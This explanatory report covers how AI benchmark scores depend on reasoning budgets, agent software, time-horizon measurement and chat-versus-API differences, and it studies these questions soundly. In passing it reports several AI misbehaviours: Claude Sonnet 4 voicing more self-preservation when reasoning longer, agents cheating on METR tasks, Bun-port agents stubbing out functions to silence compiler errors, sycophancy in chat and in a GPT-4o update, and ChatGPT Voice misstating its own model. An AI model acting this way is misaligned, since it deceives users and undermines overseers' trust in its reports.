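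| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

TerminalBench gained nearly as much per doubling of its budget as FrontierMath did (last column). Its total gain is small mostly because the researchers raised its budget by little more than a third. This suggests that it has more left to gain than they imply by grouping it with SWE-Bench Pro as a programming test with little room to improve. All the gains are averages over six models that differed widely. On FrontierMath, the spread between models was almost as large as the average gain.

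Programming scores also rise a lot when smaller budgets are increased. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro when the budget goes from 1 million tokens to 10 million. On SWE-Bench Pro, at least, nearly all the gain comes before the budget reaches 16 million.

Similar results appeared in December 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported that an early version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing, which roughly halved the error rate. This was an expensive way to reduce errors, but computing gets cheaper. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) notes that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score at about 15% of the cost per task. GPT-6.2 Sol came out less than eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, so results that only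 a well-funded group can afford may be affordable for many people a few months later.

### Why a score needs its budget

Astra can score 43 or 57 depending on the effort setting, so neither number means much without it. A comparison between models can mislead in the same way if one of them had more tokens, time or attempts. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% at operating a computer, taking about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes, so Astra's lead didn't come from working longer. For the launch of Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic plotted score against cost from low effort to max, according to claudefa.st, but the accompanying table gave only each model's best published result.

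A fixed budget can be useful for measuring a trend, though the scores may be far below what a model can do. AISI has kept a cap of 2.5 million tokens in one series of hacking tests so that it can compare models over time. It says the cap artificially lowers success rates. But without the cap, the newest models solve so many of the tasks that AISI can't work out how long a task they can handle.

A tester who wants to know the most a model can do has to show that more budget would no longer help. If the score is still rising when the money runs out, the result is only a lower bound. McFadyen and colleagues check this by comparing the score at the full budget, B, with the score at half of it:

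g = (score at B − score at B/2) / log₁₀ 2

Here g is the number of points that a tenfold increase in budget would add if the score kept rising at the same rate. A curve counts as nearly flat when g is below 1, meaning the last doubling added less than 0.3 points.

By this standard, all ten models that took AISI's short hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, and all six models on TerminalBench were still improving at 10 million. On HealthBench, all six levelled off within 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early while later ones generally kept improving, so a limit found for one generation may not apply to the next.

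A model's curve can flatten because the model is stuck or because it has little left to gain. On The Last Ones, which has 32 steps, both the oldest and the newest models tested levelled off. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, seems to have got stuck, while the newest, Mythos Preview, had already completed most of the steps.

A flat curve can also result from the test's design, such as a time limit that stops the model or a summary that leaves out something it needed. In the study by McFadyen and colleagues, software ended a run if the model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. When the models got no feedback, this rule ended more than 90% of runs on four of the five tests, and few runs used their whole budget. The flat curve on HealthBench is therefore good evidence that the models ran out of new answers under these conditions, but much weaker evidence that no use of 10 million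 tokens could improve medical advice.

Testers can't raise budgets forever, and the security company Irregular has proposed using cost per success as a guide, meaning the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. With a tiny budget almost nothing succeeds, so each success is very expensive. The cost per success falls as the budget grows, then rises again when most of the extra money goes to runs that have already gone wrong. The budget that minimizes it is sensible for someone who wants many successes cheaply, but an attacker who needs only one may be willing to spend far more.

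### When more thinking doesn't help

The highest effort setting is not always the best. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 reports that the model did best at high effort, not max, on Vending-Bench, a test of running a simulated vending-machine business. Claude Fable 5.1 also got its top score at the setting just below max in one version of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. Premium versions don't always score higher either. In 2025, ARC Prize measured OpenAI's o3 at 6.5% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.83 per task, and o3-pro at 4.9% for $7.55. Small differences like these may be due to chance, but the extra spending didn't improve results much.

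GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are stranger. The test consists of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and total costs for its standard set-up:

| Effort | Score | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 |
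| Extra High | 59.3% | $37,317 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 |

Max effort got the best score and cost the least, probably because a model that works out the rules early needs fewer moves, and every move costs money. It's harder to explain why a little reasoning did worse than none. In a second set-up, where the software preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting. Effort hardly mattered there, so the way scores change with effort can depend on the software around the model.

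Longer reasoning can also make a model fail at something easy. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) told models that they had, for example, an apple and an orange, then asked how many fruits they had, with irrelevant sentences about probabilities in between. The answer was always two. Claude Opus 4 got nearly every question right with little or no reasoning, but only 85% to 90% right when it reasoned at length. With five distracting sentences, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest. The models kept trying to use the irrelevant numbers.

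Gema and colleagues measured DeepSeek R1's fall to 30% by collecting five answers to each question and sorting them by length. A model may write more when its reasoning has already gone wrong, so length could be a symptom of the mistake rather than its cause. When the researchers set the reasoning budget themselves, DeepSeek R1's steep decline disappeared. Claude Opus 4's accuracy still declined, so its result is better evidence that extra reasoning can do harm.

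The researchers designed these questions to produce such failures, and on ordinary arithmetic tests the same models stayed accurate when they reasoned for longer. The models are also well over a year old. But Claude Sonnet 4 also expressed a stronger wish for self-preservation when it reasoned for longer, so a safety test at a single effort setting could miss a change in how a model behaves.

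## What do tools and agent software change?

Tools let a model do things it can't do by thinking longer, such as looking up this morning's news or running a program to see whether it works. Agent software lets the model work for hours and correct mistakes along the way. How much this helps depends on the task and on how good the software was to begin with. On one set of puzzle games, better software around the same model nearly tripled its score. On a set of mostly programming tasks, the agent products that OpenAI and Anthropic sell did no better than general-purpose agent software.

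### The agent loop

A language model only produces text, so it can't open a file or click a button. To build an agent, a developer writes software, called a scaffold or harness, that finds instructions in the model's output and carries them out.

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent why a till program adds up some orders wrongly. The agent software sends the model this request with a list of the available tools. The model replies with a command to run the till program's tests. The agent software runs them and adds the result to the text, which shows that the total in one test should have been 120 but was 118. It sends the longer text back to the model, which replies with a request to read the file that calculates discounts. This continues until the model gives a final answer or the run reaches a limit on time or tokens.

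The model has no memory between rounds, so it can use earlier findings about the job only if the software includes them in the text it sends. What the software keeps therefore matters a great deal.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes several versions of the loop. In the simplest, ReAct, the model acts, sees the result, and repeats. In Triframe, before every action, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several others propose actions, and others rate the proposals. OpenAI's Codex is close to ReAct but has a better tool for editing files. In Anthropic's Claude Code, the main agent can also start other agents to search through code or plan the next steps.

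### What each tool adds, and what free users get

TechRepublic's *What Is Free on ChatGPT in 2026?* (2026) and Engadget list what free accounts offered in August 2026:

| Addition | What it makes possible | Free ChatGPT account |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | Answers about recent events, with sources to check | Yes |
| Running code | Exact calculations, charts, analysis of large tables | Limited |
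| Files | Work on the user's own documents and images | Limited uploads, 500 MB of storage |
| Memory | Use of facts from earlier conversations | More limited than on paid plans |
| Long runs | Research reports, programming, office jobs with many steps | Limited Deep Research, Codex and Work |
| Several agents | Splitting up a large job, or having one agent check another | Not listed as a free feature |

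So free users can try an agent, though in August they could reach Work only through the desktop app. But users who stay in the ordinary chat window will usually see only a short version of the loop, such as a web search followed by an answer.

### Errors over a long task

Small error rates add up when one uncorrected mistake ruins the job, as in the 20-step break-in. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time has a 36% chance of completing 50 steps. Raising its per-step accuracy to 99.5% raises that chance to 78%.

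If the 98% agent notices and fixes four out of five mistakes, its rate of uncorrected mistakes falls from 2% to 0.4% per step, and its chance of finishing rises to about 82% (0.996⁵⁰). This agent makes four times as many mistakes as the 99.5% agent but finishes slightly more often.

| Agent | Chance of finishing 50 steps | Length of task it finishes half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 98% per step, no repairs | 36% | 34 steps |
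| 99.5% per step, no repairs | 78% | 138 steps |
| 98% per step, repairs four mistakes in five | 82% | 173 steps |

Repairing four mistakes in five therefore lets the agent handle tasks about five times as long. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that repairs require no extra work and that every mistake is equally easy to notice, but it shows why running tests and reading error messages is so valuable. A programming agent often finds out within seconds that something is wrong, whereas an agent that misjudges the market in a business plan gets no error message, so the mistake stays in the plan.

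METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge needed for any single step. Agents also don't always fix the mistakes they notice. In one of METR's later test runs, Claude Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, recognised only at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In several other runs, it used most of its limited queries on a script that didn't print the results, so it learned nothing from them.

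### The same model with different software

The clearest evidence comes from tests that keep the model fixed and change the software around it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to work out. OpenAI then looked at what the test's standard software did between moves.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two problems with the software running the model. After every move, the software discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the software also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long histories instead of cutting them. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output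 tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

OpenAI sells the API that has these settings, so it has an interest in the result. But the effect was even larger when ARC Prize, which runs the test, preserved GPT-6 Astra's reasoning. At low effort, the model's score rose from 17.5% to 98.0%. On the games it solved both ways, the model was about 3.7 times as fast with its reasoning preserved and used about half the tokens. ARC Prize now reports both results. The standard software gives every company's model the same minimal conditions, while the other version measures what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it.

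Comparing models' scores is misleading when the scores come from different agent software. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, though the two models ran on different software. TNW had earlier published the same comparison without that caveat. With the standard software, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, so most of the improvement came from the model.

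ARC Prize also ran Astra with the ability to write and execute code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened in the game. Human testers had no such tools. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

METR found no such benefit from specialised agent software. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 with the bare ReAct loop and with Claude Code, and GPT-5 with Triframe and with Codex. Claude Code and Codex are commercial products that their developers had tuned for these models. When METR repeatedly resampled its results to allow for chance, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.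 METR hadn't found major improvements in its smaller trials of other models since April 2025 either.

This may be partly because people normally use these products interactively. GPT-5 ended many of its Codex runs by offering to do more work, although there was no user.

The two sets of results are compatible. METR's own software let the models see the results of their actions, whereas ARC's standard software discarded information that the models needed. Fixing a bad set-up can therefore help a lot, even if refining a decent one may help little. METR's evidence covers only a few models, all from 2025, so it can't rule out a larger effect for newer ones.

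### How long a task can an agent finish?

The last column of the table above measures task length in steps. METR measures it by how long a human expert needs to do the task. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task the agent is expected to complete half the time.

To measure it, METR pays people with an average of about five years' relevant experience to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. It then has the agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve that relates the success rate to the human time. In a simple form, the curve is:

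p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%. If β were 1, an agent with a 40-hour horizon would complete 80% of 10-hour tasks and 20% of 160-hour tasks.

A horizon of h hours refers to how long the tasks take people. The agent is usually several times faster on tasks that it completes. Its chance of success is about even across tasks of that length, but it varies from task to task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

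The horizon has grown very quickly. METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours and 49 minutes. Its successor, Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, is METR's latest update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, gives GPT-6 Astra's horizon as about a human work week and the current doubling time as about 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold under METR's original trend of doubling every seven months.

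### What the time horizon leaves out

The individual values are much less certain than the trend. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and the one for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The models were completing most of the tasks, so METR had few hard ones left to tell strong models apart. By May, it was warning that values above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks.

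It is also hard to measure how long people take to complete long tasks. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the suite it introduced in January, and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with different assumptions about the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people's times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

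Equal proportional increases in the length of tasks AI can complete may not represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

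Another difficulty is that an agent can sometimes cheat by getting a passing score without doing the task. METR uses both software and people to check the runs for signs of cheating. With GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the runs with cheating.

The biggest limitation of METR's results is the kind of work they cover. The main tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and an automatic test of success. METR found that time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. The 50% success rate used to define these horizons is also too low for many jobs, some of which are worth automating only above 98%.

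The November update included work that requires more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that models designed new AI evaluations and METR staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One reason is probably that developers can most easily train models on tasks where software can check the answer. Without such a check, an agent also has more trouble noticing its mistakes while it works.

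*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the METR trend with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style time horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam projected the METR-style horizons from the models' scores on a general index, so the exact ratios are somewhat uncertain. But even a much smaller ratio would mean that an agent with a week-long horizon on METR's tasks can't be trusted with a week of ordinary office work.

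### Rewriting Bun in 11 days

In May 2026, AI agents rewrote Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript code, in a different programming language. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how they did it. Jarred Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025, so this is a company's account of its own product. The project is a good example of what a chat window doesn't reveal, because nobody could have done it by typing requests into a chatbot and copying out the answers.

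Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of code in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves at the right moment. Mistakes in doing so were causing crashes and memory leaks. Rust's compiler, which turns source code into a program a computer can run, rejects many of these mistakes. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to rewrite it in Rust, and says the team would never have attempted it.

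Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, running up to 64 copies at once. For each task, one agent wrote the code and two others looked for reasons it was wrong. The reviewers saw only the change, not the first agent's reasoning. Another agent then made the corrections.

After the agents had translated all 1,448 files, the compiler produced about 16,000 errors, which the agents used as a list of things to fix. They then turned to Bun's own tests, which contain more than a million individual checks and don't depend on the language Bun is written in. In two days, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. After 11 days, every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, and Sumner reports that nobody had skipped or deleted any tests. At API prices, the work would have cost about $165,000.

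Sumner's own part was substantial:

- Sumner chose to translate the whole program at once and as literally as possible, so that the team would still understand the result.
- Three hours of discussion with Claude produced a written guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust. Sumner then had the agents try it on three files before starting on the rest.
- For most of the 11 days, Sumner watched the output and changed the agents' instructions when something went wrong. Early on, agents were interfering with one another's unfinished work. Later, some got rid of compiler errors by replacing the functions that caused them with empty placeholders.
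- Before accepting the new version, Sumner compared much of the code with the original, checked that the tests were really running, and tried the program by hand.

The agents also had advantages that few year-long projects offer. The old program showed exactly what the new one should do, and the compiler and tests caught huge numbers of mistakes. This put them in the same situation as the agent that repairs four errors in five. The port also doesn't mean Fable 5 has a time horizon of several years, because METR doesn't count a job as one long task if people can easily split it into independent parts. Much of the translation could be split by file, though the work of making the parts function together was harder to divide.

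A million checks did not catch every mistake in the rewrite from Zig to Rust. The rewrite introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed, and most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line that updated a list was inside a safety check. Zig runs such checks in every version of a program, but Rust removes this type of check from the version that users get, so the feature worked for the developers but broke for some users.

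Claude Code has run on the Rust version of Bun since June 17. Willison (2026) searched an installed copy and found the names of 563 Rust source files in it. Sumner writes that Claude Code started slightly faster on Linux but otherwise "barely anyone noticed".

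## Does the chatbot people use perform like the model that was tested?

The chatbot people use usually doesn't perform exactly like the model that was tested. Most testers use the API, while the public uses a website or app. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same questions through the API and the chat interface. The chat versions scored 3.4 percentage points lower on average. The difference can be much bigger when the model that answers isn't the one advertised, as happened in a viral video of ChatGPT's voice feature in September.

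### What comes between the user and the model

When a tenant asks ChatGPT whether a lease allows a cat, OpenAI's software selects the model and sets how long it may reason. It puts hidden instructions ahead of the question and may add saved facts about the tenant. Other software may check the reply for unsafe content. A developer who sends the same question through the API chooses the model and reasoning effort, and by default gets no hidden instructions or memory.

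OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* and the company's help pages give examples of each layer:

| Layer | What it does | Example from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | Set the tone, format and rules | In January 2026 OpenAI changed them to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational |
| Routing | Picks the model that answers | In 2025 OpenAI sent conversations with signs of acute distress to a different model |
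| Default effort | Sets how long the model reasons unless the user changes it | OpenAI shortened it twice in early 2026 |
| Context limit | Caps how much text the model can take into account | In June 2026 OpenAI gave Plus users 32,000 tokens with Instant, but 256,000 if they selected Thinking by hand |
| Memory | Adds facts from earlier chats | OpenAI leaves it out of temporary chats unless the user turns it on |
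| Filters and monitoring | Block, change or stop a reply | OpenAI may pause a conversation with Astra if its monitoring finds a possible misreading of the user's instructions |
| Fallback | Replaces the model when a user reaches a limit | From March 2026, subscribers who used up GPT-5.4 Thinking got GPT-5.4 mini, which wasn't in the menu |

Some of these additions, such as memory, help the user. The chat product may therefore do better than the bare API on some real tasks, even if it does worse when testers turn the additions off.

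### The same questions through the API and the chat window

Wang and colleagues at Stanford University tested seven systems on nine sets of questions between March 6 and May 24, 2026. They asked each question five times through the API and five times on the company's website, using software to type it into the chat box. They sent the API and website queries within seconds of each other so that a model update was unlikely to affect only one.

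The testers also turned off memory and tools. Gemini's web search can't be turned off, so they asked the model not to use it. With these obvious differences between a chat product and an API removed, the study measures only the remaining ones: hidden instructions, unseen routing, effort settings, filters, and perhaps a different version of the model.

The table shows the average score of the seven systems on each test.

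| Test | Task | API | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science questions | 99.0% | 98.6% |
| GSM8K | School maths problems | 98.7% | 97.0% |
| HellaSwag | Choosing how an everyday scene continues | 94.4% | 93.5% |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 94.7% | 93.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 92.0% | 89.1% |
| WinoGrande | Choosing which of two words fits a gap | 93.8% | 88.5% |
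| BBQ | Questions that tempt a model to rely on stereotypes | 93.3% | 91.1% |
| AA-Omniscience | Expert-level facts | 49.9% | 46.0% |
| AITA | Not siding with whoever is asking | 79.1% | 67.2% |

For the first six tests, Wang and colleagues used 858 especially informative questions out of 28,659, so these aren't the scores the full tests would give. A language model extracted most of the answers, and a researcher who checked 1,280 of its extractions by hand agreed with 98.7% of them.

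AITA accounts for more than a third of the average gap. Without it, the gap is about 2.4 points. But even a small drop in accuracy can mean many more mistakes on a test where nearly every answer is right. On GSM8K, the error rate rose from 1.3% through the API to 3.0% in chat.

The AITA test uses posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum sided with the writer of each original post. The test pairs each post with a version told from the other side, in which the writer is at fault. A model fails if it backs the writer both times. The seven systems failed 21% of the time through the API and 33% of the time in chat. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 27% of the time through the API and 56% in chat, so testing it only through the API would have found about half as much flattery as its chat users got on the same posts.

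### Results by system

All seven systems scored lower in chat, but by different amounts. The last two columns of this table show how often two attempts at the same question were both right or both wrong.

| System | Points lost in chat | Same result twice, API | Same result twice, chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 4.6 | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 4.3 | 97.1% | 96.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.7 | 96.7% | 95.7% |
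| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 | 97.8% | 96.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.4 | 98.4% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 2.4 | 95.0% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 1.9 | 96.8% | 95.2% |

Agreement averaged 96.9% through the API and 94.8% in chat. The two ChatGPT systems had by far the largest drops in consistency.

GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 94.0% on WinoGrande through the API but 75.0% in chat, and two chat attempts had the same result only 77.5% of the time. Shorter reasoning in the app can't explain the whole drop, because GPT-5.4 scored 85.4% through the API with reasoning switched off.

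Of the 63 combinations of system and test, the API did better by a statistically significant margin in 40, and 21 showed no significant difference. Chat did better in the other two, both with GPT-5.3 Instant. On HellaSwag, it scored 91.3% in chat and 88.3% through the API, and on BBQ it scored 93.9% and 91.5%.

The systems' rankings also differed between the API and chat. On WinoGrande, Claude Sonnet led the smaller Claude Haiku by five points through the API but trailed it by 0.7 points in chat. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.52, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The correlation was only 0.11 on MMLU, where all the systems scored between about 92% and 96%, but 0.96 on AA-Omniscience, where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%. Chatbot users can therefore infer very little from a lead of one or two points on an API leaderboard, but a lead of 30 points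 will probably persist in chat.

Wang and colleagues' data don't support their claim that moving from the API to chat can lower performance as much as "downgrading a full model version". They found an average difference of 4.5 points between GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Instant, but they averaged the size of the differences without regard to which model did better. The newer model scored lower on eight of the nine tests, and downgrading would have raised scores by 1.3 points on average.

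All the accounts were paid (ChatGPT Enterprise, Claude Pro and Google AI Pro), so the study doesn't measure the gap for free users, who also get a smaller model and lower limits. It also doesn't cover the long, difficult tasks on which small and large models differ most.

### Attempts to reproduce the chat results

Wang and colleagues tried two ways to copy the app's settings through the API, but neither worked reliably. If one had, the gap wouldn't matter much.

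They began with the hidden instructions. Versions of these circulate publicly for five of the seven systems, though they may be incomplete or out of date. Adding them to the API requests lowered consistency from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the chat figure of 94.8%, but didn't close the accuracy gap. Wang and colleagues report that the average size of that gap went from 6.5 points to 6.4. Averaging their published results for the 45 combinations of system and test gives an increase from 3.8 to 4.2.

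The instructions had large effects, but they often moved scores in the wrong direction or by the wrong amount. On AITA, they raised Claude Opus 4.6's API score from 79.2% to 88.0%, although its chat score was 68.1%. They lowered Gemini 3 Flash Fast's API score from 85.8% to 55.9%, well below its chat score of 66.8%. They lowered GPT-5.4 Thinking's API score from 84.8% to 73.4%, close to its chat score of 75.6%.

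The researchers then varied reasoning effort and how randomly the software picks each token, testing four models on BBQ and HellaSwag. The randomness settings made no significant difference in any of the eight combinations of model and test, and reasoning effort made a significant difference in only one, by 2.2 points. However, the gaps on these two tests were fairly small. The researchers didn't try these settings on AITA or WinoGrande, where the gaps were larger, so reasoning effort could still explain part of those gaps.

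The tests showed little sign that the time of day or the account mattered. On BBQ, three ChatGPT accounts scored between 90.7% and 93.9%, a spread that could be due to chance. The remaining possible explanations are unseen routing, differences in how the companies run the models, and different versions in the app and the API under the same name. Outsiders can't tell these apart, because companies generally don't disclose exactly which version produced a chat reply.

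### The voice that called itself GPT-6

The gap is easier to see in ChatGPT's voice feature. In April 2026, Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, pointed out that it ran on a much older and weaker model than people might expect. The feature gave its knowledge cutoff (the date when its training data ended) as April 2024, which fitted a model from the time of GPT-4o. Willison quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who contrasted the voice feature's blunders on simple questions with OpenAI's best paid version of Codex, which could spend an hour restructuring a whole code base.

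OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's old voice model with GPT-Live-1 in July. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features such as Voice and Dictation. The new model can listen and speak at the same time, and it chooses many times a second whether to talk, wait or use a tool. When a question needs a web search or deeper reasoning, it can pass the work to a stronger text model (GPT-5.5 at launch) and keep the conversation going until the result arrives. Free users got a smaller voice model, GPT-Live-1 mini.

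This design works only if the voice model passes on the right questions. The day after the launch, a content creator known as Husk asked it how many times the letter e appears in "seventeen", and it answered two instead of four, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Just Can’t Beat This TikToker*. Counting letters sounds easy, which may be why the voice model didn't pass the question on.

On September 9, OpenAI began letting Voice use GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra for harder questions. Four days later, Husk posted a new video of the same test. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) reports that ChatGPT said its underlying model was GPT-6 and called it "pretty much" the smartest available. It then spelled "seventeen" correctly but counted three e's instead of four, and kept that answer each time Husk corrected it.

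An OpenAI employee replied to Husk that Voice was still using GPT-Live-1, and that it could have delegated the question but hadn't. Husk asked why a user's objection didn't make it delegate, which the employee called a "good point".

The video is good evidence of a fault in ChatGPT Voice but almost no evidence about GPT-6, which apparently never received the question. It also shows that a chatbot can misidentify its own model. A language model can't inspect the system it runs on, so it can name itself correctly only if its training or instructions supply the right name. Users had some reason to trust the answer, though, because OpenAI had written in October 2025 that ChatGPT would continue to tell users which model was active when they asked.

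### When a company changes the defaults

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it tried to replace its long menu of models with a router that would select the best way to answer each request. Zeff (2025), in *ChatGPT’s model picker is back, and it’s complicated*, reported that OpenAI added "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" settings the following week. Two people who asked GPT-5 the same question could get quite different amounts of reasoning, depending on the setting or how the router handled the request.

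Automatic switching lasted for about another year. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 Instant could still switch to Thinking on a hard question, but OpenAI warned that ChatGPT might not show this if the reasoning was brief. According to Leviim's *ChatGPT Models Explained*, a software company's guide, OpenAI ended the switching for Plus and Pro users on September 14. OpenAI says that typing "think harder" doesn't change the level from Instant for these subscribers. ChatGPT can still switch for safety reasons, and it may continue with another model when a user reaches a Thinking limit.

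The default matters because most people leave it alone. The Decoder notes that ChatGPT's users largely ignored the menu for switching models. Users who do choose a setting can't be sure it will keep working the same way. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI reduced the thinking time of GPT-5.2 at its Standard and Light settings because, it said, users preferred faster answers. The same update accidentally reduced the Extended setting, which people choose when they want more thought. OpenAI restored it on February 4, after 25 days in which the model did less reasoning under the same model name and setting label.

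A developer can also change the model itself without changing its name. OpenAI updated GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, and withdrew the update four days later because the model had become too eager to agree with users. A test of GPT-4o for flattery the week before would have been accurate only for a version that many people were no longer using. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, in less than a week, after its automated monitoring flagged more content than before.

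### What one session can show

If ChatGPT solves a hard problem and the user can verify the answer, the configuration they used can solve that problem, though perhaps not often. A failure is weaker evidence of what ChatGPT can do, because the same configuration might succeed on another attempt and a different one might succeed every time.

The study by Wang and colleagues suggests that asking a chatbot the same question again is a weaker check on its answers than people might expect. Across the nine tests, chat answers were wrong about 15.1% of the time, and in 5.2% of cases one of two attempts at a question was right and the other wrong. On average, the first attempt was the wrong one in half of those cases, or 2.6% of the total. So for every 15.1 wrong first answers, about 2.6 became right on the second attempt and 12.5, or about 83%, stayed wrong. If mistakes had occurred at random, only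 15% would have stayed wrong.

These were short test questions, and the exact percentage won't apply to ordinary conversations. But a user who gets the same wrong answer three times may be seeing one configuration repeat one mistake, as Husk did. Changing the configuration is a better test than repeating the question. A ChatGPT subscriber can open a temporary chat, which by default leaves out memory and custom instructions, then select the model and a higher effort setting. If the answer is now right, the first failure was probably due more to the settings than to the limits of the product.

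Free users can check much less. If Luna still gets the answer wrong after they press Think, they can't find out in ordinary chat whether Sol or Astra would have got it right.

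## How often are public impressions of AI capability wrong?

Nobody has measured how often the public is wrong about what AI can do, but there is better evidence about particular kinds of mistakes. Most Americans don't know how a chatbot produces its answers. People overrate AI on some tasks and underrate it on others. The clearest pattern is that most forecasters, including AI researchers, have expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.

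### What counts as wrong

A belief about AI can be right for one task, configuration or date and wrong for another. For example, in AISI's hardest simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off could break into a company's computer network by itself, but GPT-5.6 Sol could not, and a year ago no model could. A free ChatGPT user who says "AI can't do that" is probably right about the chatbot they use and wrong about the strongest systems.

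It helps to separate four kinds of error:

- **Ignorance of how AI works**, such as thinking that a chatbot copies its answers from a database.
- **Underestimates**, such as thinking that no AI can write a working program.
- **Overestimates**, such as trusting a chatbot with sums that it often gets wrong.
- **Wrong forecasts**, such as expecting AI to need another 30 years to solve a famous mathematics problem.

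People can judge accurately what AI does without knowing how it works, just as many drivers who couldn't explain satellite navigation have a fair idea of when to ignore it. Most surveys measure people's knowledge of how AI works or their general attitudes toward it, and few compare their beliefs about what it can do with measured results.

### The quiz that most Americans failed

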